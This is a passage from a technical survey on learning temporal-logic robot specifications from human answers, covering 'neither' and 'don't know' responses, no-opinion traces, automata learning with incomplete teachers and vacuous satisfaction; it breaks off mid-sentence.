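If the target is among the candidates, a preference between two unacceptable traces at most slows the learner down. Suppose the robot's learner has four candidates: F room1, F room2, and a version of each with ∧ G¬collide added. It shows the original pair, and the user prefers the room-1 trace, so the learner deletes F room2. It then compares {room1} with {room2}, and the user, who wants room 2, prefers {room2}. The learner deletes both formulas that require room 1, which leaves only the target, F room2 ∧ G¬collide.

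This holds in general because a truthful preference deletes only wrong candidates. Shah and colleagues prove that if the target is among the candidates, their algorithm almost surely identifies it after finitely many questions.

Without that assumption, the same answer can end the search. If F room1 and F room2 are the only candidates, the user's preference for the room-1 trace eliminates F room2. The algorithm stops when at most one candidate remains, so it returns F room1. The resulting robot goes to the wrong room and may hit things on the way.

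A learner that moves from simple formulas to more complex ones can stop before the target comes within range if the person is forced to choose between two unacceptable traces. Shah and colleagues search infinite classes in this order, looking for the lowest level of complexity at which exactly one candidate survives. If F room1 and F room2 are the only survivors at a low level, a forced choice leaves exactly one of them, so the search stops there. Rejecting both traces separately would have emptied that level and sent the learner on to the next.

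For this reason their guarantee for infinite classes also relies on an equivalence oracle, a teacher who can either confirm a finished formula or give a trace on which it is wrong. In the experiments a program does this by comparing the formula with the known target. They acknowledge that asking a teacher to check a formula is often impractical and that learners approximate the check with tests. A user who could reliably check a finished formula would have much less need for questions about traces.

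### An empty candidate set

An empty candidate set can mean that the target was missing or that the person made mistakes, as with PICK. Prasad and colleagues name a third possible cause, which is that the person was not clear about what they wanted and gave labels that don't fit the description.

Learners respond to this in opposite ways. PICK keeps the answers and replaces the formulas. When a user revises their description, the tool generates new candidates and automatically applies all the earlier labels to them, so the user doesn't have to repeat the labelling. In the robot example, the two rejections would immediately delete any new candidate that permits those collisions. PICK also shows the earlier labels together so that the user can spot and correct mistakes, and changing a label can restore a deleted candidate.

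The other way is to keep the formulas and discard answers. To cope with labelling errors, Shah and colleagues' learner looks for an unsatisfiable core, a group of answers that no formula in its class can satisfy together, and drops them. This makes sense in their robustness test, where the program flips a proportion of the teacher's answers and the target is always in the class, but not when the target is missing. In the robot example, both rejections are correct, but neither F room1 nor F room2 fits both. Dropping either rejection brings back a wrong candidate and removes the evidence that the target was missing. Shah and colleagues also suggest alerting the user, who can then correct or drop the answers. This is safer because the user knows whether they meant to reject both traces.

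If the user rejects the same traces when asked again, a slip is unlikely and the learner should look for new formulas. Asking the user why they rejected a trace would suggest what those formulas should include.

### Adding a "neither" answer

The simplest way to let someone reject both traces in one step is to add a "neither" button. Evidence on such buttons comes mainly from language model research, where people choose between written answers, and from market research, where they choose between products. None of the studies below used traces.

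Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, show mathematically what a forced choice leaves out. They study reward models, which are programs trained on people's choices to score the answers of a language model. In their setup, people can also reject every answer on offer. If answers *a* and *b* have rewards R(a) and R(b), the probability that a person chooses *a* is

exp(R(a)) / (1 + exp(R(a)) + exp(R(b)))

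The 1 in the denominator stands for "neither", whose reward is fixed at zero. An answer with a positive reward is acceptable, and one with a negative reward is not.

If one pair of traces has rewards 3 and 2 and another has −2 and −3, people forced to choose pick the better trace 73% of the time in both pairs, because only the difference in reward matters. When they can also answer "neither", they reject the first pair 3.5% of the time and the second 84% of the time. Forced choices within each pair, however many, can't show that the first pair is good and the second is bad.

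Rho and Lee also tested systems that generate several answers and return the one with the highest score. A standard system returned more than twice as many unacceptable answers when it generated 32 answers as when it generated 1. On a task based on IMDB film reviews, they cut these cases by 70% by training the reward model with the "neither" option and adding a rule against returning any answer below a set quality. Some of that improvement presumably comes from letting the system return nothing, which is equivalent to letting a learner end with an empty candidate set.

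People often use such a button when they have one. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models and can vote for either answer, for a tie, or for "both are bad". In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that did not change between May 2023 and August 2024, and found that 17.1% were for "both are bad". The option can therefore account for a sizeable share of answers, though this figure does not measure how often both traces in a pair would be unacceptable.

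The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair of models also rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share of votes for a winner fell by almost as much, and ties stayed level. Among the 2024 votes that named a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend. Chen and colleagues suggest that voters reject both answers when even the better one falls below their standard, and that this standard rose over time, though they can't tell a higher standard from closer scrutiny of the answers. Choosing the better of two answers doesn't depend on the standard in the same way.

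This favours comparisons for a learner of temporal rules. If a user becomes stricter partway through, their early and late labels describe different targets, and that change alone may leave the candidate set empty. The risk is probably small within one session, because the drift on Chatbot Arena took months and voters were no harsher right after seeing a strong model. It should also matter less for a rule such as "never collide", which has no sliding standard, than for a judgement of quality.

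*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gave annotators six grades of preference between two responses and a seventh option, "Neither response is valid", which the guidelines reserve for egregious cases. Three to five people judged each pair, and a single "neither" removed the pair from the dataset. That is reasonable when the goal is to rank responses, but a learner that did the same with traces would discard the judgments that could reveal a missing target. Rho and Lee recommend treating a high rate of "neither" as a warning about the program that generates the options. For a trace learner, the warning would apply to both its candidates and its search for traces.

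### Whether "neither" lets people avoid hard questions

The main objection to a "neither" button is that people will press it to avoid a difficult choice. Someone who would be happy with either of two products on its own might still put off buying when they see both. If a user presses the button out of indecision, the learner will treat both traces as unacceptable and delete candidates it should have kept.

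Market researchers have studied this with conjoint analysis, which estimates what buyers value from their choices among product descriptions. In two such studies, Brazell, Diener and colleagues (2006), in *The no-choice option and dual response choice designs*, found that people's use of the no-choice option had more to do with how attractive the products were than with how hard the decision was. This supports reading "neither" as a judgement about the options, although difficulty may still play some part. They also found that adding or removing the option caused little systematic change in people's relative preferences. However, Parker and Schrift (2011), in *Rejectable Choice Sets*, argue that offering a no-choice option can alter what people choose even when they don't use it. A learner therefore shouldn't treat preferences collected with the button as interchangeable with those collected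 without it.

The design of the question can also reduce avoidance. HelpSteer3-Preference asked for a justification of one or two sentences with every answer, so choosing "neither" saved no work. Labeling each trace separately has a similar advantage, because rejecting both takes as many clicks as accepting one and rejecting the other. If the screen also offers "unsure", a user who can't decide doesn't have to claim that both traces are bad.

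"Neither" also hides which option was better. A user who rejects both robot traces has told the learner nothing about the room. To deal with this, Brazell and colleagues recommend a dual response, in which people first choose among the products and then choose again with the option of taking none. Hung, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Response in Conjoint Analysis*, found that people considered their budget only at the second step, which suggests that the two steps measure different things. Their model's estimates with the dual response were also 30% more efficient than those of a standard model with a single response. For chatbots, Chen and colleagues similarly recommend a forced choice plus a separate judgement of acceptability on every comparison.

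The learner could ask which of the two traces is better and then whether the better one is acceptable. If it isn't, membership-respecting preferences imply that the worse one isn't either, so two answers give the learner both labels and a ranking. In the robot example, the second answer would delete both F room1 and F room2. The learner could still use the ranking as a hint about where to look for new candidates, and it would be a good hint about the room if the learner had made sure that both traces contained the same collisions.

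## Differences the person does not care about

A user may have no opinion about a trace, unlike a user who rejects both traces in a pair and so has an opinion about each. Suppose the delivery robot has a lamp. The user wants objects delivered, but someone else in the building decides about lights, so the user has no view on whether the lamp may be on. The learner's two remaining candidates are F deliver and F deliver ∧ G¬lamp, which also bans the lamp. The learner shows the user {deliver, lamp}, a single step at which the robot delivers with its lamp on. F deliver accepts this trace and the other formula rejects it. If the user has to answer yes or no, they will make up an answer, and the learner will delete a formula that suited them.

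### The no-opinion region

A person's intention sorts all traces into three sets:

- L⁺, the traces that are acceptable
- L⁻, the traces that are unacceptable
- N, the no-opinion region, where the intention settles neither

In the example, L⁻ contains every trace without a delivery. Of the traces with a delivery, L⁺ contains those in which the lamp stays off, and N contains those in which the lamp is on at some step.

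A formula φ is adequate if it is right wherever the person has an opinion:

L⁺ ⊆ L(φ) and L⁻ ∩ L(φ) = ∅

When both candidate formulas are adequate, they accept every trace in L⁺ and reject every trace in L⁻, so any trace that separates them lies in N, the set of traces the person does not care about. No search can find a better trace for such a pair. The person's answer is uninformative because neither formula matches the intention better than the other.

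Automata theory has an equivalent notion. *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* (Laumen, Snel and Vaandrager, 2026) defines an automaton as separating two disjoint languages if it accepts every word in the first and rejects every word in the second. An adequate formula separates L⁺ and L⁻ in the same way.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a different user says that the lamp may be on or off. This user permits both {deliver} and {deliver, lamp}, so both are in L⁺, and F deliver is adequate but F deliver ∧ G¬lamp is not. When the user accepts {deliver, lamp}, the learner correctly deletes the formula that bans the lamp. A person can therefore be indifferent to the lamp and still give a fully informative answer about the rule. If they say "I don't care", the learner has to find out whether they mean "both are fine" or "I have no view on whether that's fine".

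LTL can express only permissive indifference. Slides by Prasad and colleagues include feedback from a tutoring program that explains *x* U *y* to students as "Once y holds, it doesn't matter whether x is true or false," meaning that the formula accepts the trace either way. Every formula accepts or rejects every trace, so a learner has to record separately which traces the person has no opinion about.

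The sentence from those slides about a motor that is always on until the robot reaches its destination is harder to classify. One formula for it is motor U dest. A stricter one, motor U (¬motor ∧ dest), also requires the motor to be off at some step when the robot is at the destination, and on at every step before that. The shortest trace that separates them is {motor, dest}, where the robot is at its destination with the motor on. One user might mean the stricter formula, another might mean the looser one, and a third might never have thought about what happens on arrival. The trace is in the no-opinion region only for the third user, but all three could have written the same sentence, so the learner can't find the region by analysing the sentence.

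Opinions can also form later. Suppose the third user says that the running motor doesn't matter, and an engineer then explains that it will drain the battery before the next delivery. The user now rejects the trace. Defining N by the person's present opinion is more practical than defining it by what they would think after hearing every consequence, which no learner can observe. Under this definition, N can shrink as the person learns more.

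If the user keeps their earlier verdicts, a new opinion can make an adequate formula inadequate but not the reverse. A learner that has kept every adequate formula can therefore filter them again, while one that forced an answer earlier may have deleted the formula it now needs.

The question can also prompt the user to form an opinion. Prasad and colleagues say that one benefit of PICK is that rating examples helps users understand their own lack of clarity. A question about a trace in N may therefore help the user even when it gives the learner no information about which formula the user originally meant.

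### Equal preference, ignorance and slips

Three other situations can look like a missing opinion, and each calls for a different response.

| Situation | Example | What the learner should do |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion | The user has no view on whether the lamp may be on | Keep both formulas |
| Equal preference | The user finds two deliveries equally good | Delete formulas that accept only one of them |
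| Not knowing | The user would have to look up the building's rules on lights | Wait, or ask someone who knows |
| Slip | The user clicks the wrong button | Ask again |

The preference queries of Shah and colleagues keep equal preference apart from the answer "incomparable", which is the closest they come to "no opinion". A single "no difference" button would merge the two, and this can make honest answers look contradictory. Take three deliveries:

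- *a* is slow, with the lamp off.
- *b* is quick, with the lamp on.
- *c* is slightly faster than *a*, with the lamp off.

A user with no view on the lamp may be unable to rank *b* against *a* or *c*, and so press "no difference" for both pairs, even though they prefer *c* to *a*. If "no difference" meant "equally good", *a* and *c* would also have to be equally good, which contradicts that preference. Shah and colleagues' learner would treat the contradiction as a labelling error and look for answers to drop, although the user made no mistake. Recording both answers as "incomparable" avoids the contradiction.

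Because an "incomparable" answer deletes nothing, Shah and colleagues' learner tracks how useful comparisons have been and asks for labels instead when most come back incomparable. This helps when the user can judge each trace but can't rank them, but not when the user has no opinion about a trace, because the only labels are "acceptable" and "unacceptable".

Asking again can correct a slip but not a made-up answer, and made-up answers can add up to a strange rule. Suppose the user with no view on the motor says yes to {motor, dest}. This deletes the formula that requires the motor to stop. The learner then shows {motor};{motor, dest}, and this time the user happens to say no, which deletes motor U dest. A formula of size 7 still fits both answers:

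dest ∨ (motor U (¬motor ∧ dest))

The formula requires the motor to stop on arrival unless the robot starts at its destination. It is adequate because it accepts everything the stricter formula accepts and nothing that `motor U dest` rejects. But the exception comes entirely from two arbitrary clicks.

### How irrelevant distinctions add up

Suppose the robot also has a horn and a fan, and the user has no view on those either. The learner can add any selection of G¬lamp, G¬horn and G¬fan to F deliver, which gives 2³ = 8 adequate formulas. No two are equivalent. For example, the trace {deliver, lamp} separates a formula that bans the lamp from one that doesn't.

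In general, k independent distinctions of this kind leave 2^k adequate formulas. Each yes-or-no answer splits the remaining formulas into two groups and eliminates one group. In the worst case the larger group always remains, so at least 2^(k−q) formulas are left after q answers, and reaching a single formula takes at least k answers. If all 2^k formulas are equally likely, no ordering of the questions brings the average below k.

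For the robot, three questions are enough if each trace shows a delivery with one device on. Poorly chosen traces can require more questions. For example, only F deliver accepts a delivery with all three devices on, so a "no" to that trace eliminates only one of the eight formulas.

There are fewer formulas when distinctions overlap. Banning the lamp altogether already bans it during deliveries, so these two rules give three different formulas instead of four. A size limit also reduces the number, since a limit of 8 leaves room for only two bans. But a large class contains distinctions that nobody would think of. For instance, F deliver ∧ ¬lamp bans the lamp only at the first step, and it is also adequate.

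These questions can also make the other answers worse. Prasad and colleagues warn that asking many questions, however simple, can exhaust people and lead to errors. If a learner first asks about the lamp, the horn and the fan, the user may be tired by the time it asks about something they care about.

### Why an exhaustive learner ends with these questions

Roy and Huang's exhaustive learner stops only when it can't distinguish any remaining candidate from its hypothesis. Correct labels for traces in L⁺ and L⁻ never delete an adequate formula. If the class contains two adequate formulas that aren't equivalent, both survive until the learner asks about a trace in N. It may ask some of these questions early, particularly if it picks traces that split the candidates evenly. But once all the remaining candidates are adequate, every further question is about a trace in N. The dialogue then ends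 with a series of questions the user can't answer, and the user has no way to say so. Roy and Huang's learner accepts "unsure" when it asks what kind of thing is wrong with its hypothesis, but not when it asks for a label. (A question about the empty trace is an extreme case.)

Roy and Huang also tested a version that stops earlier. It compares the hypothesis with only three rivals per round and stops if none of them leads to a question. Depending on the order of rivals, it asked up to 2.5 fewer questions on average when any trace was allowed, and 1.8 to 3.8 fewer in the simulated environments. But it missed the target in 44 of 400 runs when any trace was allowed and in 135 of 320 runs in the environments.

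Roy and Huang checked each final formula against the target on up to 300 random runs of the environment, which exposed only 21 of the 135 misses. They estimated that each of the other 114 disagreed with the target on at most 0.2% of random runs.

A real user might have no opinion on some of those disagreements, in which case the formula would be adequate. The experiment can't show how often this would happen, because its teacher is simulated. Knowing that a disagreement is rare can't replace asking the user about it, because a collision may be just as rare and the user would certainly mind it.

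In the workflow on the slides by Prasad and colleagues, PICK keeps generating traces as long as several candidates remain, so clicking "unsure" doesn't end the dialogue by itself. If two candidates differ only on traces in N and the user answers "unsure" every time, no votes change and the workflow as drawn never finishes.

### Teachers who may answer "don't know"

Researchers in automata learning have studied incomplete answers for about twenty years. Most of their algorithms build on L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* keeps a table with a row for each beginning of a word and a column for each ending. Each cell records whether the teacher accepts the beginning followed by the ending. If two rows are identical, the learner treats the two beginnings as leading to the same state. When the teacher's missing answers leave cells blank, the learner may be unable to tell whether two rows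 are identical.

*Learning Finite-State Machines from Inexperienced Teachers* (Grinchtein and Leucker, 2006) presents a learning method in which the teacher may answer "don't know". The learner fills in as much of a table as it can by asking questions, then uses a SAT solver to find a small machine that fits the incomplete table. If the teacher answers every question, the method is as efficient as Angluin's.

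*Automata Learning with an Incomplete Teacher* (Moeller, Wiener and colleagues, 2023) uses an SMT solver to fill in the blanks in the learner's table. Laumen (2025), in a seminar talk with the same title, explains that the completed table must meet two conditions: the rows that stand for states must all be different, and taking one more step from any state must lead to a row that already stands for a state. If the solver can't meet both conditions, the learner tries every way of adding one more state and puts the resulting tables in a queue. The method returns the smallest automaton that agrees with the teacher's positive and negative examples, but the queue grows quickly. Laumen gives an average learning time of 0.12 seconds for automata with five states and 1,498 seconds (about 25 minutes) for automata with eleven.

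The newer algorithm by Laumen and colleagues stores answers in a tree of words instead of a table, so it needs no queue. It also records every word that got a "don't care" answer, because asking about it again would bring no new information. It solved almost all the problems in a benchmark collection within 200 seconds each, while the implementation by Moeller and colleagues solved only about half.

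These algorithms decide how to classify traces in the no-opinion region by choosing the smallest automaton. In the lamp example, F deliver needs two states and F deliver ∧ G¬lamp needs three, so the learner would return F deliver. This tie-break is harmless if the user really has no opinion, but it is not evidence that the user permits the lamp.

### Missing opinions and missing knowledge

Grinchtein and Leucker say a teacher might not answer because part of the machine is unspecified or unobservable. *Learning Minimal Deterministic Automata from Inexperienced Teachers* (Leucker and Neider, 2012) adds that finding the answer may require too many resources. Laumen and colleagues use one symbol for "don't care", "don't know" and "maybe".

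While the learner is collecting answers, it can treat missing opinions and missing knowledge alike as blanks, but the difference matters when it has to decide whether a hypothesis is good enough. Any way of filling in a blank is fine if the person has no opinion, but only one is right if the person lacks knowledge. In Grinchtein and Leucker's set-up, an oracle checks whether the finished machine is equivalent to the real system, which makes sense if the system has a definite behaviour that the teacher can't see. Laumen and colleagues use a weaker check, the validity query, which tests only for adequacy, that is, whether the hypothesis accepts all of L⁺ and rejects all of L⁻.

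The mathematical models of such teachers also mostly fit missing knowledge. *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (2017), a survey, lists teachers who withhold the answer with a fixed probability, at most a fixed number of times, or on a limited fraction of questions. In each case an answer exists and the teacher doesn't give it. A fixed probability is a poor model of missing opinions, because the learner's search leads to traces the user has no opinion about. A user might have an opinion on 95% of random traces and still have none on the learner's last five questions.

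In *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher* (Stan, Pommellet and Jacquot, 2026), the teacher has a class of acceptable languages rather than a single hidden target, and the learner may return any language in the class. The teacher answers "yes" if every language in the class contains the word, "no" if none does, and "don't know" if only some do.

Their teacher can also say that if one word is accepted, another must be too. People have conditional opinions like this. A user might have no view on whether the motor may run after arrival, but still insist that if it may run for two steps, it may also run for one. The three sets L⁺, L⁻ and N can't represent this, because both traces are in N and the opinion is about whether accepting one requires accepting the other. A formula can therefore be adequate by the definition above and still violate the user's condition.

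Replacing every "don't know" with a fixed answer can turn a problem that has a solution into one that doesn't. Stan and colleagues describe an earlier method that did this when searching for a language to prove that a system is safe. Always answering "no" makes the smallest acceptable language the target, and always answering "yes" makes it the largest. They point out that there may be no finite automaton that recognises either of these, even when one recognises some language in between.

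### When to stop and what to return

The learner could use a validity query to decide when to stop, but a user can't check a formula against every trace they have an opinion on. The learner has to rely instead on which traces the user declines to label, and one declined trace is weak evidence. For example, a user with no view on {deliver, lamp} might still object if the lamp stayed on all night.

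Roy and Huang use a statistical bound to test their final hypothesis, and the same bound gives the number of declined traces a learner would need to conclude that a user has few opinions about a difference. Suppose the learner draws P random traces on which two formulas disagree, and the user declines them all. With 95% confidence, the user has an opinion on at most about 3/P of such traces, weighted by how likely the learner is to draw them. After ten declined traces, the user could still have opinions on up to 30%, and lowering that to 5% takes 60. That is too many questions to ask about a lamp the user has no view on, so it is more sensible to show two or three quite different traces, then set the distinction aside and report it as undecided. The learner can stop when it has settled or set aside every difference.

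If the learner then returns a single formula, the result is convenient for a planner but doesn't show which parts the user chose and which the learner filled in. The full set of adequate formulas does show this, but three undecided devices already produce eight formulas, and twenty would produce more than a million.

A three-valued automaton represents the undecided cases directly, because each of its states is accepting, rejecting or unknown. In the lamp example it has four states, one for each combination of whether the robot has delivered and whether the lamp has been on, and only the state where both have happened is unknown. Stan and colleagues describe an algorithm called L^Sep that learns such an automaton by treating "don't know" as a third kind of answer. But the learner has to identify accurately which traces the user has no opinion on, which means asking more questions about them.

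The best result for most users is one formula and a list of undecided cases, each with an example trace, so twenty undecided devices take twenty lines. For the robot, the learner could return F deliver and list the lamp, the horn and the fan, with {deliver, lamp} as the example for the lamp. The user can see what they left undecided and return to it if they form an opinion.

A planner can also use the list. If it adds a ban for each undecided device, the robot will deliver with them all switched off, which every adequate formula in the example accepts. If that is impossible, perhaps because the lamp comes on automatically in the dark, the learner has a good reason to ask about the lamp again. It can now tell the user that banning the lamp would mean no deliveries at night, and the user may well have an opinion about that.

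## Separation that rests on vacuous satisfaction

A user can know exactly what a delivery robot should do and still be unsure how to label a run in which it does nothing. Such a run separates G(pickup → F deliver) from F deliver. It violates F deliver because nothing is delivered, but it satisfies G(pickup → F deliver) only because the robot never picks anything up, so the requirement to deliver never applies.

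### How researchers define vacuity

The idea of vacuous satisfaction comes from model checking, in which a program checks whether every possible run of a system satisfies a formula. If the formula requires an acknowledgment after every request, a system that never produces a request passes. Beatty and Bryant called this "antecedent failure" in 1994. A few years later, Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa found that it was common. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) quotes the IBM group's experience that about 20% of specifications pass vacuously when engineers first verify a new hardware design, and that these passes "always point to a real problem" in the design, the specification or the environment.

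Beer and colleagues also gave the first general definition. A system satisfies a formula φ vacuously if it satisfies φ and some subformula s of φ does not affect the result, which means that the system satisfies every formula obtained by replacing s in φ with any other formula.

Testing one formula as x is usually enough, even though there are infinitely many. Kupferman and Vardi extended the method to more expressive logics in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*, and used polarity to choose that formula. A subformula has positive polarity if it is under an even number of negations, and negative polarity otherwise. (The condition of an if-then rule is negative, because a → b means ¬a ∨ b.) Replacing a positive occurrence with *false*, or a negative one with *true*, makes the formula as hard to satisfy as any replacement could. If the system still satisfies the formula, it would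 do so with anything in that place.

Armoni, Fix and colleagues (2003) point out in *Enhanced Vacuity Detection in Linear Temporal Logic* that this shortcut fails when the same subformula occurs with both polarities. For example, lamp → X lamp means that if the lamp is on at the first step, it is still on at the second. The trace {lamp};{lamp} satisfies this formula, but would violate it if the lamp went off at the second step, so the lamp matters. Replacing both occurrences of lamp with *true*, or both with *false*, hides this because the trace still satisfies the resulting formula.

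Armoni and colleagues therefore let the truth value of s vary freely from step to step, and say that s does not affect the formula only if the formula holds under every such variation. They prove that this definition agrees with Beer and colleagues' definition, and with the one-constant test, whenever s has a single polarity. Adding an unrelated proposition to the model can change the result under the older definition, but not under theirs. Gurfinkel and Chechik later extended the newer definition to logics that can compare alternative futures, and their version agrees with Armoni and colleagues' for LTL.

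### A test for one trace

A learner shows the user one trace instead of a whole system. Lorenzo Bacchiani gives a test for this case in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*. Let strengthen(φ, s) be φ with s replaced by the constant that makes φ harder to satisfy. Then s does some work on a trace τ if

τ satisfies φ, but τ does not satisfy strengthen(φ, s)

If τ satisfies both, it satisfies φ vacuously in s. *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, by Purandare and Somenzi, similarly describes vacuity detection as a search for properties that hold and would still hold if strengthened.

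Bacchiani's example uses FrozenLake, a small grid world in which an agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. The formula is

F goal ∧ G¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset)

The last part says that after visiting a square marked *act*, the agent must visit one marked *reset*. With *false* in place of *reset*, F reset can never hold, so the last part becomes a ban on *act*:

F goal ∧ G¬hole ∧ G¬act

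Two paths reach the goal in eight moves, and an ordinary evaluation would score them the same. The first avoids *act* and also satisfies the strengthened formula, so it doesn't need *reset* to satisfy the original. The second visits *act* and then *reset*, but fails the strengthened formula, so it does need *reset*.

The strengthened formula is always at least as strict as the original, so *s* affects whether a trace satisfies the original exactly when the trace separates the two formulas. If a user accepts the path that avoids *act*, the learner still can't tell whether the user wants a reset after every *act* or no *act* at all.

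Whether a trace satisfies a formula vacuously depends on which part of the formula the learner tests. The trace {pickup};{deliver} satisfies G(pickup → F deliver). Replacing *deliver* with *false* gives G¬pickup, which the trace fails, so its satisfaction of the original formula depends on *deliver*. Replacing *pickup* with *true* gives GF deliver, which on finite traces means that the last step is a delivery. The trace still passes, so its satisfaction doesn't depend on *pickup*. Adding an empty step to the end, which gives {pickup};{deliver};{}, makes satisfaction depend on both parts.

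Many good questions use a trace that satisfies a formula vacuously, meaning that some part of the formula doesn't affect the result. Suppose the candidates are F room1 and F(room1 ∨ room2), and the learner shows {room2}. The trace satisfies only the second formula, and *room1* doesn't affect that result. The learner still finds out from the user's answer whether visiting room 2 is enough. A learner that avoided all vacuous traces would lose questions like this one. The troublesome case is antecedent failure, where the condition of a rule never comes true, so the trace never shows the robot following or breaking the rule.

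### Robots that learn to avoid the rule

A learner may take its traces from a trained robot instead of a formula search, and training can make vacuous traces more common. Among runs that satisfy the formula, Bacchiani measured the fraction in which the chosen part has no effect on whether the formula is satisfied. He trained 50 agents in FrozenLake with each of three rewards and compared each agent with others that had nearly the same task reward and chance of satisfying the formula.

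Agents rewarded only for satisfying the formula tended to avoid the reset rule. They scored 0.237 higher on average than comparable agents (95% interval 0.145 to 0.325). Adding a signal for progress towards satisfaction had the opposite effect, with scores 0.165 lower than comparable agents' scores. The ordinary task reward made no clear difference. A route through *act* and *reset* was equally good, so the map did not force these results.

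The kind of reward had this effect only in the FrozenLake environment, so the result shows that the effect can occur, but not how often. In Taxi, every trained agent avoided the maintenance warning, whatever its reward. A user who labelled only those runs could not tell the learner whether a warning should lead to a maintenance visit, because no run contained a warning. When a rule is never triggered and the agent can avoid its condition, Bacchiani advises engineers to add scenarios that force the condition to occur.

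### Two delivery rules and an idle run

With some pairs of formulas, no scenario can help. Let

φ = G(pickup → F deliver)

ψ = F deliver

The one-step trace {} separates them, because φ accepts it and ψ rejects it. In fact, every trace that φ accepts and ψ rejects contains no pickup. The proof is short:

1. ψ rejects the trace, so no step contains a delivery.
2. Suppose that some step contained a pickup. Since φ accepts the trace, there would have to be a delivery at that step or later.
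3. That contradicts the first point, so no step contains a pickup.

Conversely, φ accepts and ψ rejects every trace with neither a pickup nor a delivery, so these idle traces make up this whole side of the difference. They all satisfy strengthen(φ, deliver), which is G¬pickup, so they satisfy φ vacuously. A longer trace would only add steps in which the robot neither picks up nor delivers anything.

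The other separating traces are those that ψ accepts and φ rejects. They contain a delivery, and also a pickup with no delivery at the same step or later. The shortest is {deliver};{pickup}, where the rule's condition becomes true at the second step and the robot breaks the rule. If the robot must pick up an object before delivering it, {pickup};{deliver};{pickup} also separates the specifications, because the robot delivers the first object and keeps the second.

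A search for the shortest separating trace, such as Roy and Huang's, will choose the idle side, because {} has one step and {deliver};{pickup} has two. (If the search allows a trace with no steps at all, it will choose that.) This matters because the two sides ask about different things:

| What the user wants | {} | {deliver};{pickup} |
|---|---|---|
| A delivery for every pickup (φ) | accept | reject |
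| At least one delivery (ψ) | reject | accept |
| Both | reject | reject |
| Either one | accept | accept |

Someone who buys a delivery robot may well want both φ and ψ to hold, and would then reject both traces. If φ and ψ are the only candidates left, the choice of trace decides which wrong formula survives, as it did with the two rooms. Showing {} leaves ψ, which lets the robot deliver one parcel and keep the rest. Showing {deliver};{pickup} leaves φ, which the robot can satisfy by staying in its dock. The formula this user needs, φ ∧ ψ, has size 8 when written this way, so a learner with a lower size limit may not have it among its candidates.

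### What "acceptable" means on an idle run

Suppose a user watches the robot stand still and the learner asks whether this is acceptable. The user could take the question in two ways:

- Did the robot break a rule? It didn't, so the user says yes.
- Did the robot do its task? It didn't, so the user says no.

On most traces the two readings lead to the same answer. A robot that picks up a parcel and never delivers it has both broken the rule and failed at its task. But a robot that never picks up a parcel has kept the rule without doing its task, so the person's answer depends on which reading they use, and the learner can't determine the reading from the answer alone.

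How much information the answer loses depends on how users' readings of the question interact with what they want. Suppose that φ and ψ are equally likely, and that half of all users think about whether the trace breaks a rule while the other half think about whether it completes the task. In the worst case, the reading alone decides the answer, so the first group says yes and the second says no. Each answer is then equally likely under both formulas and gives no information about which one the user wants.

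A milder case is probably more realistic. Users who want ψ always reject the idle run because they regard "deliver something" as a rule in itself, while users who want φ accept it half the time. The answer then gives about 0.31 bit of information. Only users who want φ ever say "yes", but they also give a third of the "no" answers, and a learner that deletes φ after every "no" would be wrong in those cases.

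The user's answer may also depend on who controls the condition. In their request example, Gurfinkel and Chechik assume that the environment controls the requests, so a server that received none has done nothing wrong. A delivery robot, however, controls its own pickups, so it could leave ten parcels waiting and still satisfy φ, much as some FrozenLake agents avoided the reset rule by staying off the *act* square.

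The trace {} doesn't show whether any parcels were waiting. One user may picture an empty loading dock and accept the run, while another pictures a full one and rejects it, though both want the same thing. If the learner also has a proposition *waiting*, it can show {} and {waiting} as separate traces, and these users will agree on both. Without that proposition, no formula in the learner's language expresses what they want, so none of the candidates is correct.

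The figures from IBM don't establish how people answer such questions. A formula passes vacuously in model checking only if some part of it makes no difference on any run of the system, which is a good reason to suspect a mistake. A single run without a request is ordinary. The engineers were also interpreting a program's results on their own specifications rather than labeling traces.

The closest test with people used the RedBlue rule in the PICK study, which has the same form as φ, with the red light replacing the pickup and the blue light replacing the delivery. A trace in which the red light never comes on satisfies the rule vacuously. But the published accuracy covers the rule as a whole, so we can't tell whether such traces caused more errors than others. The even split between readings in the calculation above is therefore only an assumption.

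### When the idle question is the right one

A learner should sometimes ask about idle runs. For example, the candidates φ and φ ∧ ψ disagree exactly where φ accepts and ψ rejects, which by the proof above happens only on idle runs. A learner that never asks about idle runs therefore can't choose between the two formulas from the user's labels.

The choice can matter a great deal. A hospital that keeps a robot on call, with no work on most nights, might want φ, while a company that pays for one delivery run per shift might want φ ∧ ψ. Both users have a firm opinion about the idle run, so if they understand the question, their answer gives the learner a full bit of information. A learner that skipped the question would probably return the smaller formula, φ, and the company would get a robot that is allowed to stay in its dock for the whole shift.

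This also shows how vacuous satisfaction differs from a missing opinion. A program can detect vacuity from the formula and the trace alone, but whether the trace lies in the no-opinion region depends on the user. The hospital accepts the idle run, the company rejects it, and a third user may never have thought about it.

If the user does care, the question needs rewording. "Is this acceptable?" could become "If there is nothing to pick up, may the robot do nothing?" or a different question, "Must the robot make at least one delivery in every run?" The company in the example might answer yes to the first, because nobody can deliver parcels that don't exist, and yes to the second, because it is thinking of a normal shift. The learner would then know that it needs the proposition *waiting*.

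Some users are happy for the robot to be idle on any particular run, as long as it can make deliveries on others. This is a requirement on the set of runs, so no LTL formula about a single trace can express it. *Synthesizing Non Vacuous Systems* describes a tool that handles requirements like this when it builds a system from a specification. For each strengthening of the specification, the system must have at least one run that violates the strengthened version. The tool can keep adding such runs even after the system satisfies the specification non-vacuously, and the user decides when the result matches their intent.

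### Searching for a trace that exercises the rule

Researchers call a run that satisfies a formula non-vacuously an interesting witness. For the rule about requests, Gurfinkel and Chechik (2004) describe it as a computation that satisfies the rule and contains a request. A learner can demand one by adding a condition to its search. To find a trace that φ accepts and another candidate χ rejects, and on which the part s of φ does some work, it searches for a trace that satisfies

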